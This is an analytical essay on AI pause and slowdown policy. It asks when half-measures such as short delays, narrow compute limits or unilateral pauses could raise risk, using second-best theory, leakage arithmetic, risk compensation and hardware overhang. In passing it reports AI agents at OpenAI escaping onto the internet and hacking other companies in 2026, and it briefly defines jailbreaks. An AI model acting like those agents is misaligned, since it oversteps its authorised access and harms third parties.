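# When half-measures on AI safety are worse than either extreme

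## What does it mean for a half-measure to be worse than either extreme?

A half-measure on AI safety is a step that falls short of a fuller version in strength, duration, coverage or sincerity. A limit on computing power is weak if few projects would ever reach it. A six-week delay to one model is short, a law that binds developers in a single country is narrow, and a pledge that a company does not mean to keep is insincere. Many people argue that steps like these can do more harm than either doing nothing or acting fully.

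The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called training compute, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some proposed rules apply once training compute reaches a set level, because a developer can work out the figure before the model exists.

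A pause is a temporary halt to some activity, such as large training runs, and its meaning is only clear if we know which activities continue. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops either its frontier training runs alone or both those runs and its smaller-scale capabilities research. Its staff move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The fullest form of restraint is international. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an "off switch", a shared ability to monitor and restrict AI, which could later lead to a moratorium on frontier development.

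People want AI development slowed because they think it is dangerous and close. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) divides opinion into roughly two schools, one that expects a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one, and another that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be powerful enough to destroy the world in less than three years. Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, belong to the second school and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has put the existential threat at more than 50%, though he also called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments.

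AI companies now share the worry. White reported in September 2026, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that major developers had backed an appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slower pace. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds the case for restraint strong in principle, but holds that the hard questions are practical ones about which forms of restraint are feasible and which would do any good.

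### Three different claims

Critics of half-measures often conflate three claims, which are easier to tell apart with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody acts and 5% if the world adopts the full measure.

- **Less than hoped.** Supporters expected the half-measure to cut the risk to 10%, and it cuts the risk only to 18%.
- **Worse than nothing.** The half-measure raises the risk to 25%. It has backfired.
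- **Worse than both extremes.** The 25% is higher than the 20% that comes with inaction and higher than the 5% that comes with the full step.

A partial AI rule can raise total risk only if it redirects danger and the redirected danger is greater than the danger the rule removes. A half-measure that redirects nothing may waste money, as half a bridge does, without adding danger. A flood wall with a gap can do harm because water that would have spread thinly across the plain pours through the gap and floods the houses behind it more deeply than if there were no wall. A partial AI rule can redirect danger in a similar way if a rival speeds up, a company moves its training abroad, or chips pile up while training waits.

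Many critics of recent AI safety steps think they are too small, not that they are worse than doing nothing. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland wants a much longer international slowdown and called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, but he did not suggest that the world would be safer without them. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* similarly argues that light regulation can do little about AI systems with the wrong goals but can still help at the margin. Mandatory safety tests, for instance, have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time.

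### Compared with what?

If the full step is better than doing nothing, then any half-measure that is worse than doing nothing is also worse than the full step. In that case the third claim adds nothing to the second, and the dispute is only about whether the half-measure is better than doing nothing.

Some critics think the full step is bad too. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) says a common objection to slowing AI is that advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity by enough to lower the total risk. Someone who believes this might put the risk at 40% under a permanent stop, 25% under a half-measure and 20% under no restraint. For that person, the half-measure is worse than no restraint but better than a permanent stop. Amodei thinks the middle is better than either extreme. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and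 undesirable", yet he proposes waiting periods and government powers to block risky training.

A half-measure should be compared with what would have happened without it, not with today's world. If AI is more dangerous at the end of a two-year pause than at the start, the pause has not backfired if two more years of unrestricted development would have made things even worse. The opposite mistake is to treat the present as safe. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure, and that other catastrophic risks continue while we wait for it.

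Without a half-measure, there may also be some chance that governments take the full step. If that chance is 30%, then with the first set of numbers, expected risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. If a half-measure lowers the risk to 18% wherever it stands alone, but satisfies enough people to cut the chance of the full step to 10%, expected risk rises to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 18%, or 16.7%. If the same measure had instead raised the chance of the full step to 50%, expected risk would have fallen to 11.5%. So a critic can accept that a measure does some good on its own and still argue that it does harm overall, but needs evidence about the measure's political effects to show this.

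*Against AI Half Measures*, a law-review essay, makes a claim of this kind. It calls four approaches half-measures: transparency, reducing bias, AI ethics principles, and giving individuals more choices. It objects that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

### An argument for opposite camps

Opponents of a slowdown use the argument to say that nobody should start one. Grace summarises a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless developers would get to powerful AI first.

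Advocates of a full stop use the idea that half-measures can be worse than either extreme to say that nobody should settle for less. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating* argues that partial agreements are harder to police than a full stop. Countries that allow some uses of computing power have to agree on which computations are permitted and trust each other's word on the rest. As chips get cheaper, it gets harder to be sure that nobody has secretly gathered a dangerous amount of computing power. If monitoring breaks down, enforcement could escalate to war.

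The two positions can overlap. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting individual companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about those campaigns but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

Showing that a half-measure is worse than either extreme doesn't establish which extreme is better. Someone who wants to go further also has to show that going further is possible, because if it isn't, the same reasoning leads to doing nothing. Someone who wants to do nothing has to show that the full measure is either out of reach or harmful in itself.

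### Karnofsky's ranking

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out one of the clearest rankings in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on the current path.

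His first choice would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on work to make AI more capable in general, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable general AI. Developers would move forward only in steps that carried negligible catastrophic risk. He thought the whole sequence could plausibly take decades.

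He was much less sure about what he called a "partial pause", and he feared that campaigning for the full version might produce a partial one instead. He described four:

- Some countries pause and others do not, and many researchers move.
- A temporary ban covers large training runs but leaves out algorithms, hardware and improvements to existing models. When it ends, progress could be far faster than it would have been by default.
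- Rules have so many loopholes that they work as an honour system. People who worry about the risks leave AI development, and people who worry less race ahead.
- There is no regulation, or it is badly aimed, for example at the release of language models but not their training, and the worried people leave anyway.

Karnofsky said it was hard to tell whether these would backfire, but he made guesses about two examples, with little confidence in either. He guessed that a moratorium on training runs above the current frontier, passed by the US Congress with broad public support, would probably be good. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president would probably overturn it.

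These two pauses differ in how much public support they have and how long they could last. Both are incomplete, since neither restricts hardware or algorithms, and even the good one could start with weak enforcement and no international agreement. Karnofsky expected the moratorium to signal to other countries that the threat was serious, and he hoped enforcement would then improve. In his view, a half-measure is worth having if it is likely to grow. Judging whether it will grow means predicting politics more than AI.

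Karnofsky also rejected using the argument to oppose companies' voluntary commitments to pause under certain conditions. Some people feared that governments would treat these commitments as sufficient and pass nothing stronger. He agreed that this could happen and that regulation would be necessary, but he was uncomfortable with opposing an improvement merely because others might mistake it for enough.

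### Fourteen ways to backfire

Bostrom gives the longest list of ways a pause, or the push for one, could go wrong. The list is in a section named after an economic theorem about second-best choices, and ten of its fourteen entries fall into six groups.

| Route | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Too early | The pause comes before it is useful. People decide it was pointless and are less willing to pause later. |
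| Wrong place | Work continues underground, in less cooperative states, or in the secret programmes of countries that signed an agreement. |
| Wrong people | Less scrupulous developers take over, or an exemption for national security moves the work from civilian to military hands. |
| Theatre | Badly designed rules add cost and paperwork, and box-ticking crowds out real work on risk. |
| Stored-up jump | Hardware and algorithms improve while AI development waits, and capabilities leap when the pause ends. |
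| Political reaction | Warnings that do not come true discredit the people who gave them. Some campaigners turn extreme, AI companies close ranks, and governments compete harder for a technology they now see as strategic. |

The other four entries are a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources, a longer wait for AI that could have protected people from existing dangers, an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause that becomes a permanent ban. These mostly get worse as a pause becomes longer and stricter, so they count against the full step more than against half-measures. Comparing different pauses, for example, Bostrom thinks a well-verified international prohibition might avoid the shift to military projects but would be more likely to become permanent.

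Bostrom finds a narrow pause relatively attractive, in which a single leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and resumes when a rival catches up. Karnofsky most favours the widest pause. They disagree partly about what counts as harm. Bostrom's paper weighs the interests of people alive today, for whom missing out on a cure is a serious harm, while Karnofsky's post is mainly about avoiding catastrophe.

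Bostrom concedes that calls for a pause can also help, even when they fail. Funders might give more to AI safety as a more acceptable alternative to a pause, and the world might prepare more seriously. He still judges the ways of backfiring to be "many and quite plausible", but he does not estimate the probability of any of them or weigh them together against the risk that a pause would remove. His list is therefore useful as a set of things to check, but it does not show that pauses usually do harm.

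### Why this kind of argument comes so easily

The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of objections to reform in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), an early version of the first chapter, identifies three recurring objections. According to the perversity thesis, a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. According to the futility thesis, it will change nothing that matters. According to the jeopardy thesis, it will endanger an earlier and more valuable achievement.

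Perversity, futility and jeopardy arguments all appear in the debate on slowing AI. The claim that a pause would store up a sudden jump in AI progress is a perversity argument. Grace records a futility argument, that people who slow AI will probably just die a few years later, and a jeopardy argument, that campaigning would damage the safety community's useful friendships inside AI companies. Hirschman noticed that perversity and futility are hard to argue together, since a policy can hardly have both no effect and a disastrous one. A critic who says that a pause would achieve nothing and also that it would set off a race has to give up one of those claims.

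Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen but thought them much rarer than critics claim. He thought a side effect more often reduces the benefit without eliminating it. Seatbelts may make some drivers careless and cause a few accidents, but he thought they were quite unlikely to raise total deaths. According to most local accounts, a 1936 land reform in Colombia had only led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. When Hirschman went through the historical record himself, he found that the law had various useful results.

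In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman described a memorandum on an American plan to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages. The memorandum listed every conceivable bad reaction, including fathers pressing for abortions, working off the books, or disappearing under a new identity. Hirschman thought such lists were worth making but warned that imagining a reaction is very weak evidence of how common it will be. The same caution applies to Bostrom's fourteen entries. Hirschman also criticised reformers for claiming that disaster is certain unless people adopt their programme at once. Advocates of a full stop make the same kind of claim, which needs its own evidence.

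The objections may still be true. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that both the left and the right use the three theses, and that evidence sometimes supports them but they are often speculation. Grace describes a related habit among people who worry about AI of treating a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, though she says her diagnosis may be unfair.

Hirschman expected few perverse effects mainly because governments make policy repeatedly, so they have a chance to notice and fix mistakes. This reasoning applies to a waiting period that an agency can adjust after each new model. It applies less well if a pause ends in one large jump in capability, because there might be no later chance to correct the error.

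## Under what conditions can the middle option be the worst?

Hirschman thought that reforms seldom make things worse, but Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that a partial reform can do harm even when the full reform would do good. It is harder to say when the harm will happen.

### The theorem of the second best

In textbook economics, an economy must meet certain conditions to be efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One is that every price equals the cost of making one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". A government that can't fix one fault may do better to leave another alone, or even to add a new one.

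Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives an example about tariffs. A small country makes one good, say bread, and imports two others, say butter and rice, at fixed prices and with the same tariff on both. Because of the tariffs, people eat too much bread and too little butter and rice. Abolishing both tariffs would be best, but suppose the rice tariff has to stay. Whether the government should cut the butter tariff then depends on how people use butter.

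- If they spread it on bread, cheaper butter leads them to buy more bread, which they already eat too much of, and less rice. A small cut leaves the country worse off, and the best butter tariff is higher than the rice tariff.
- If they eat it instead of bread or rice, a cut helps up to a point. The best butter tariff is somewhere between zero and the rice tariff.
- If they eat it with rice, the government should abolish the butter tariff and go on to subsidise butter.

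When people spread their butter on bread, a small cut to one tariff is worse than leaving both alone and worse than abolishing both.

The theorem removes the guarantee that a partial step helps, but it gives no reason to expect harm. In two of the three butter cases, cutting the tariff is a good idea. Lipsey and Lancaster thought a perfect economy was out of reach, so only piecemeal changes remained. They did not conclude that governments should do everything or nothing, and Lipsey argues for judging each change in its own setting.

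The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wanted a stronger presumption in favour of the textbook rules. He argued that if damage grows faster and faster as a policy moves away from the ideal, a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good, so a government that doesn't know which way to adjust should stick to the textbook rule. Lipsey replied that in the tariff example this holds only while the fixed tariff is fairly small, because at high tariffs each further increase does less extra damage than the last. His later paper *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) starts from the point that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context.

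Lipsey also accepts that the problem disappears if two parts of an economy have no effect on each other. A critic who uses the theorem against a partial AI rule therefore has to identify what the rule would make worse, and how.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator and two kinds of company. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist then adapts the system for a particular use. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire. The developer chooses its own level of safety knowing the standard and before the specialist starts work, so it can leave safety to the specialist, who is legally required to provide it. Suitable standards for both companies work better than no standard or a standard for only one, because each company can then rely on the other to do its share.

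### Measures that need each other

Many safety measures do little on their own. A limit on training compute needs inspectors who can find and count chips, and inspectors have nothing to enforce without a limit. Measures like these are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. A measure can also have a threshold below which it does nothing. If a safety technique takes two years to develop, a six-month delay may end with the technique unfinished and the dangerous system built anyway.

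Neither feature is enough to make a half-measure backfire. A government that limits training compute but sends no inspectors may waste its money, as it would by building half a bridge, but it doesn't put anyone in more danger.

A partial step raises the risk only if it makes somebody behave more dangerously or keeps the world in danger for longer. In the tariff example, the harm came from shoppers who switched from rice to bread.

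### The displacement test

Suppose a rule stops one unit of risky activity, such as one large training run. A share of that activity, L, reappears where the rule does not reach. This share is the leakage rate. Each displaced unit is h times as dangerous as the unit it replaces, and h is the relative hazard. The rule removes one unit of danger and adds L × h units elsewhere, so:

**Net reduction in danger = 1 − Lh**

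The rule backfires only if Lh is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that h is greater than 1/L.

If L is 0.3, seven in ten training runs never happen and the other three move. Those three would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous as before for the rule to backfire. If L is 0.9, the runs that move would only have to be about 1.1 times as dangerous. So when nearly all runs move, a slight drop in care is enough to cancel the benefit.

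If the displaced work is no more dangerous than before, the rule can backfire only if L is above 1. This could happen if the rule led to more activity than it stopped, for instance by prompting foreign governments to start their own projects. The relative hazard can be below 1 if work moves to developers with fewer chips and less skill, so the rule may reduce danger even if all the work moves. Economists can measure leakage rates in other industries, but the relative hazard of displaced AI work is largely a matter of judgement.

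Leakage also depends on how much of the world a rule covers, because a wider rule leaves fewer places to go. As a simple assumption, let the leakage rate equal the share of activity outside the rule. If the rule covers a share c and stops all activity there, the danger that remains is:

**(1 − c) + c(1 − c)h**

The first term is the activity the rule never covered, and the second is the activity that moved. In the table, the danger without any rule is 100.

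| Share covered | Leakage rate | Danger if h = 1 | Danger if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 94 | 131 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 75 | 125 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 44 | 81 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If displaced work is three times as dangerous, a graph of safety against coverage is U-shaped. Safety falls until the rule covers a third of the activity, returns to its starting level at two thirds, and then rises quickly. With full coverage, no activity can move outside the rule, so L is zero. If displaced work is no more dangerous than before, every extension of the rule improves safety.

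Even if the curve is U-shaped, it may be wrong to start a narrow rule but right to extend an existing one. When h is 3, raising coverage from zero to 50% increases the danger from 100 to 125, but raising it further to 75% lowers the danger to 81. So a country may have good reason to join an agreement with 50% coverage even if it thinks the agreement was a mistake.

The test adds dangers together, which is a fair approximation only when each one is small. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 67%, not 100%. Stopping one project lowers it to 59%, a fall of 8 points rather than 20. The test also ignores delay, so a training run that moves abroad and finishes two years late counts the same as one that finishes on time. And the projects that move may not be typical, so if the most reckless developers are the ones who leave,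 the relative hazard will be higher than an industry average would suggest.

In a race to superintelligence, the total amount of AI development may matter less than who finishes first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, imagines two countries in such a race. The chance of extinction is 50% if the safer country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the safer country stops alone, the rival builds it instead, and the risk rises from 50% to 60%. If both hold back, Carlsmith supposes that the risk falls to 10%. Restraint by the safer country alone is therefore the worst of the three outcomes, although formal models of AI races show that much depends on what each side expects the other to do.

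### Spending the safety gain

A developer can also undo a safety gain without any action by rivals. If its systems become safer, it may decide it can move faster or release them earlier. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied car safety in 1975. *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview by Peltzman and Strong, reports his finding that American rules from 1966 requiring seat belts and other safety devices led to more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. Even on Peltzman's figures, reckless driving cancelled the benefit to drivers but did not leave them worse off.

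Later research found smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced overall traffic deaths, though by much less than the American road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers take more risks.

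*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that study to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but in the main results they did not. However, when states with more people were given more weight, three of four versions of the analysis linked a move to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside vehicles.

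Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. He says his critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the effect. A safety measure backfires only if people more than offset the gain by taking more risks, and the road evidence mostly suggests that they offset some of it or none.

When safety improves, AI developers may increase their risk-taking more than drivers do. A reckless driver risks his own life to save a few minutes, while a company that releases a powerful system early could earn a great deal and leave most of the danger to other people. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. The method makes systems more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable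 releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

*Notes on risk compensation* also models a company that chooses how capable a system to build. If its staff think life without AI would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, they use the whole safety gain to build a more capable system, and the chance of survival stays the same. If they think life without AI would be better than a catastrophe, which is presumably the more common view, safety work can lower the chance of survival.

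A small made-up example gives the same surprising pattern, in which the company with more to lose is the one whose response backfires. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system, and let the chance of survival be S/(S + C). Suppose the company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at √C, which makes life without AI (C = 0) worth zero too. Its best choice is always C = S, so the chance of survival is 50% however much safety work anyone does.

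Now suppose that life without AI is worth 1 to the company, and survival with AI is worth 1 + √C. When S is 3, the company chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 75%. When S rises to 8, it chooses a capability of 4 and the chance of survival falls to 67%. The company was cautious at first because it had something to lose, but better safety made a bigger gamble worthwhile. Its expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, while people who share the danger but not the profits are worse off.

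The result depends on the company being free to choose C. If a regulator held capability at 1, raising S from 3 to 8 would increase the chance of survival from 75% to 89%. So a safety technique and a limit on capability can complement each other, and the technique may do harm without the limit. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, finds that worrying amounts of risk compensation can occur without competition, but that competition often makes it worse.

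Better safety can also change when someone decides to deploy a system. Suppose there is a yearly chance d of extinction from other causes, and that a safe superintelligence would end this danger. Deploying it carries a one-off risk, which safety research reduces by a fraction r each year. Someone who only wants humanity to survive should wait until the one-off risk has fallen to d/(d + r), because after that another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. If d is 0.1% and r is 10%, they should deploy when the one-off risk is about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival and puts the yearly danger at 1% would deploy when the one-off risk is still about 9%.

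Suppose the risk is now 12%, and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 8%. The frightened government deploys at once, at about eight times the risk humanity should accept. Whether the technique backfired depends on what the government would have done without it. If the government would have waited nearly three years and deployed at 9%, the technique still helped a little. But if a treaty would have held the government back until the risk was close to 1%, the technique did serious harm.

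*AI Safety* (2024) compares AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher before she falls, so the fall kills her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, a safety measure that prevents early failures might let AI become much more powerful before the first failure. The argument assumes that failure is certain, that the safety measure delays it until AI is more powerful, and that failure is worse at that point.

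The argument that a half-measure is the worst option depends mostly on failure being certain. If an early failure would cause 10 units of harm and a late one 100, a measure that allows only late failures is worth having if it cuts the chance of failure below 10%. The argument also weakens if an early failure would already be fatal, since a climber who is high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher. And it counts only against measures that help AI development continue, not against stopping development.

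### Stopping halfway through a dangerous period

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear-armed rivals that could go to war in any year. A transition risk comes with a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Slowing down adds to state risks but may make a dangerous step safer.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, would be 1% a year during a dangerous period, and would be almost nothing afterwards. If the world gets through the dangerous period in 20 years, the total risk from it is about 18%. If the world stays at today's level of technology for a century, the risk is about 10%. If it enters the dangerous period and stays there for a century, the risk is about 63%. Stopping halfway is the worst choice over that century, but staying at today's level would also bring the risk to 63%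 after a thousand years.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) put this idea into an economic model. In their model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so the total risk from a stretch of progress is the yearly risk multiplied by the time that stretch takes. Doubling the speed halves the total. If technology stops forever at a level that carries any risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Aschenbrenner had gone further in an earlier draft, warning that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity".

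The argument needs a reason to expect that the danger will eventually fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rising wealth provides one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Danger rises at first and later falls. In their main model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer and society can reduce danger by spending all its new output on safety. In their illustration, the danger today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

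Transition risks give a different result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total danger, because each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total danger doubles. If ζ is between 0 and 1, going faster lowers the total.

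A permanent halt is still safest for any ζ above 0, because the world never takes the later steps, whereas slow progress eventually takes them all. So if ζ is between 0 and 1, a full stop is safest, fast progress comes next, and slow progress is worst. When society also adjusts its safety spending optimally, faster progress can be safer even for some values of ζ above 1. In a later version under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

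These results are about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, while an AI slowdown would hold back one field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable, only the dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. They also assume that governments balance safety against consumption correctly, though they cite other researchers who think real policy is far from this. They say nothing in their paper is an argument against regulating the use of risky technology. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the earlier draft, dismissed some common objections as weak but advised readers not to change their views much because it found other objections strong.

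There is good reason to think that hurrying AI development makes each step more dangerous. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that developers who don't have enough time at each stage will fail to make the next generation of systems safe. This argument supports a ζ above 1 in the model. He worries that restraint could do more harm than good in several ways, but he thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can help significantly.

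A slowdown can also change the yearly danger. If the yearly danger stays at 1% and the dangerous period grows from 20 years to 40, the total risk rises from 18% to 33%. If the extra time lets researchers cut the yearly danger to 0.4%, the total falls to 15%. A slowdown that doubles the length of a dangerous period has to more than halve the average yearly danger to lower the total risk.

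## Does a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

Slowing AI down may change the shape of progress as well as its timing. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers wait, the end of a pause could bring a year or more of progress within a few months. Researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. The argument that an overhang would make a pause backfire has four premises:

- Chips, algorithms or money accumulate during the pause.
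- The pause ends, or developers find a way round it.
- Developers can put the stored capacity to use almost at once.
- A fast rise in capability is more dangerous than a gradual one.

If chipmakers cut production because their biggest customers have stopped buying, little accumulates. If governments keep the pause in place, nobody can use what has accumulated. And if developers need years to build new data centres, the rise after the pause will be slow.

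### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the proposals for a pause. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. They argued that if AI ever sets off runaway progress, an early "singularity" is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so the later the right software arrives, the more hardware there will be to run it on.

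*Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the term in this older sense. Enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software, so once there is one such system, there are probably a great many. This overhang arises without any restrictions, because hardware has advanced faster than software. On its own, this reasoning favours building AI early, while computing power is scarce.

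By 2023 campaigners were calling for a halt to large training runs. Critics used the idea of an overhang against them, arguing that the halt itself would create one.

### Belrose's case against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made one of the fullest versions of the case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an online debate. She argued first that engineers almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they need feedback from testing to correct it. A pause would limit alignment researchers to testing models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Belrose thought they would learn little from GPT-4 because it was already about as well aligned as anyone could ask. She did not count "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as alignment failures, since people can manipulate even the best humans.

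She also thought alignment research and capabilities research were almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, had made models both safer and more useful. She argued that alignment research stalls without strong models, citing the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. She thought their theoretical work in those years had achieved very little and may have misled the field.

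Belrose expected AI to progress gradually by default, with each system only modestly more powerful than the last, so that developers could use well-tested systems to help align new ones. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from scenarios where progress is sudden. Most pause proposals did not cover chip research, and chips' performance per dollar had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, this hardware overhang would let AI systems run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. A government could avoid a sudden jump by lifting the pause in stages, but she doubted that it would, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and the decision would have become a political fight.

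Belrose also expected work to move underground or to countries with looser rules. She concluded that unless governments carried out a pause perfectly, the overhang would probably add more risk than the extra alignment research removed, though she did not estimate either amount. She opposed even a perfect global pause because she feared that enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Later progress supports part of Belrose's claim about research, that stronger models reveal new problems. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that measures AI progress, the frontier has since advanced more than twice as fast as it does for models without this ability. Researchers who had only GPT-4 could not have studied how reasoning models reason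 or misbehave, and GPT-4 could not have carried out the hacking that OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. But the hacking also counts against Belrose's view that alignment was keeping up with capabilities, which was her reason for thinking that gradual progress was safe.

A limit on training runs would not have kept researchers at GPT-4's level. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), points out that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute. Ho also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Under a limit, alignment researchers would still have had steadily better models to work on, though not as good as they could have had without the limit. The years before 2020 are also a poor guide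 to a pause today, because researchers would now have far stronger models than they had then.

### A two-year halt in numbers

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for two years and leave everything else alone. Epoch AI provides most of the figures needed to work out the effect. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which reflects yearly growth by a factor of 3.5 in training costs and 1.49 in chip performance per dollar. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rises by 14 points a year.

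Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. It improves when better software reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× per year. Ho's best guess is 10× per year, but he thinks it could easily be anywhere from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× per year for developers matching a capability level that someone else has already reached.

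The table below uses a factor of 3. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. The example assumes that the index rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that the old trend of 14 points a year would have continued. It starts from 166, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists as the leader in September 2026.

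| Situation | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 166 |
| Two years on, no pause | 25 | 9 | 225 | 194 |
| Two years on, last day of the pause | 1 | 9 | 9 | 177 |
| Just after the pause, same budget and cheaper chips | 2.2 | 9 | 20 | 181 |
| Just after the pause, same share of a larger chip supply | 6.3 | 9 | 56 | 187 |
| Just after the pause, full catch-up | 25 | 9 | 225 | 194 |

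Capability rises by 11 points during the pause, because developers can use better software without exceeding the limit. A return to the old trend could therefore produce a jump of at most 17 points, or about 14 months of normal progress. If efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year instead of 3, the index reaches 182 during the pause and the jump shrinks to about 12 points, because more of the software progress happens while the pause is in force.

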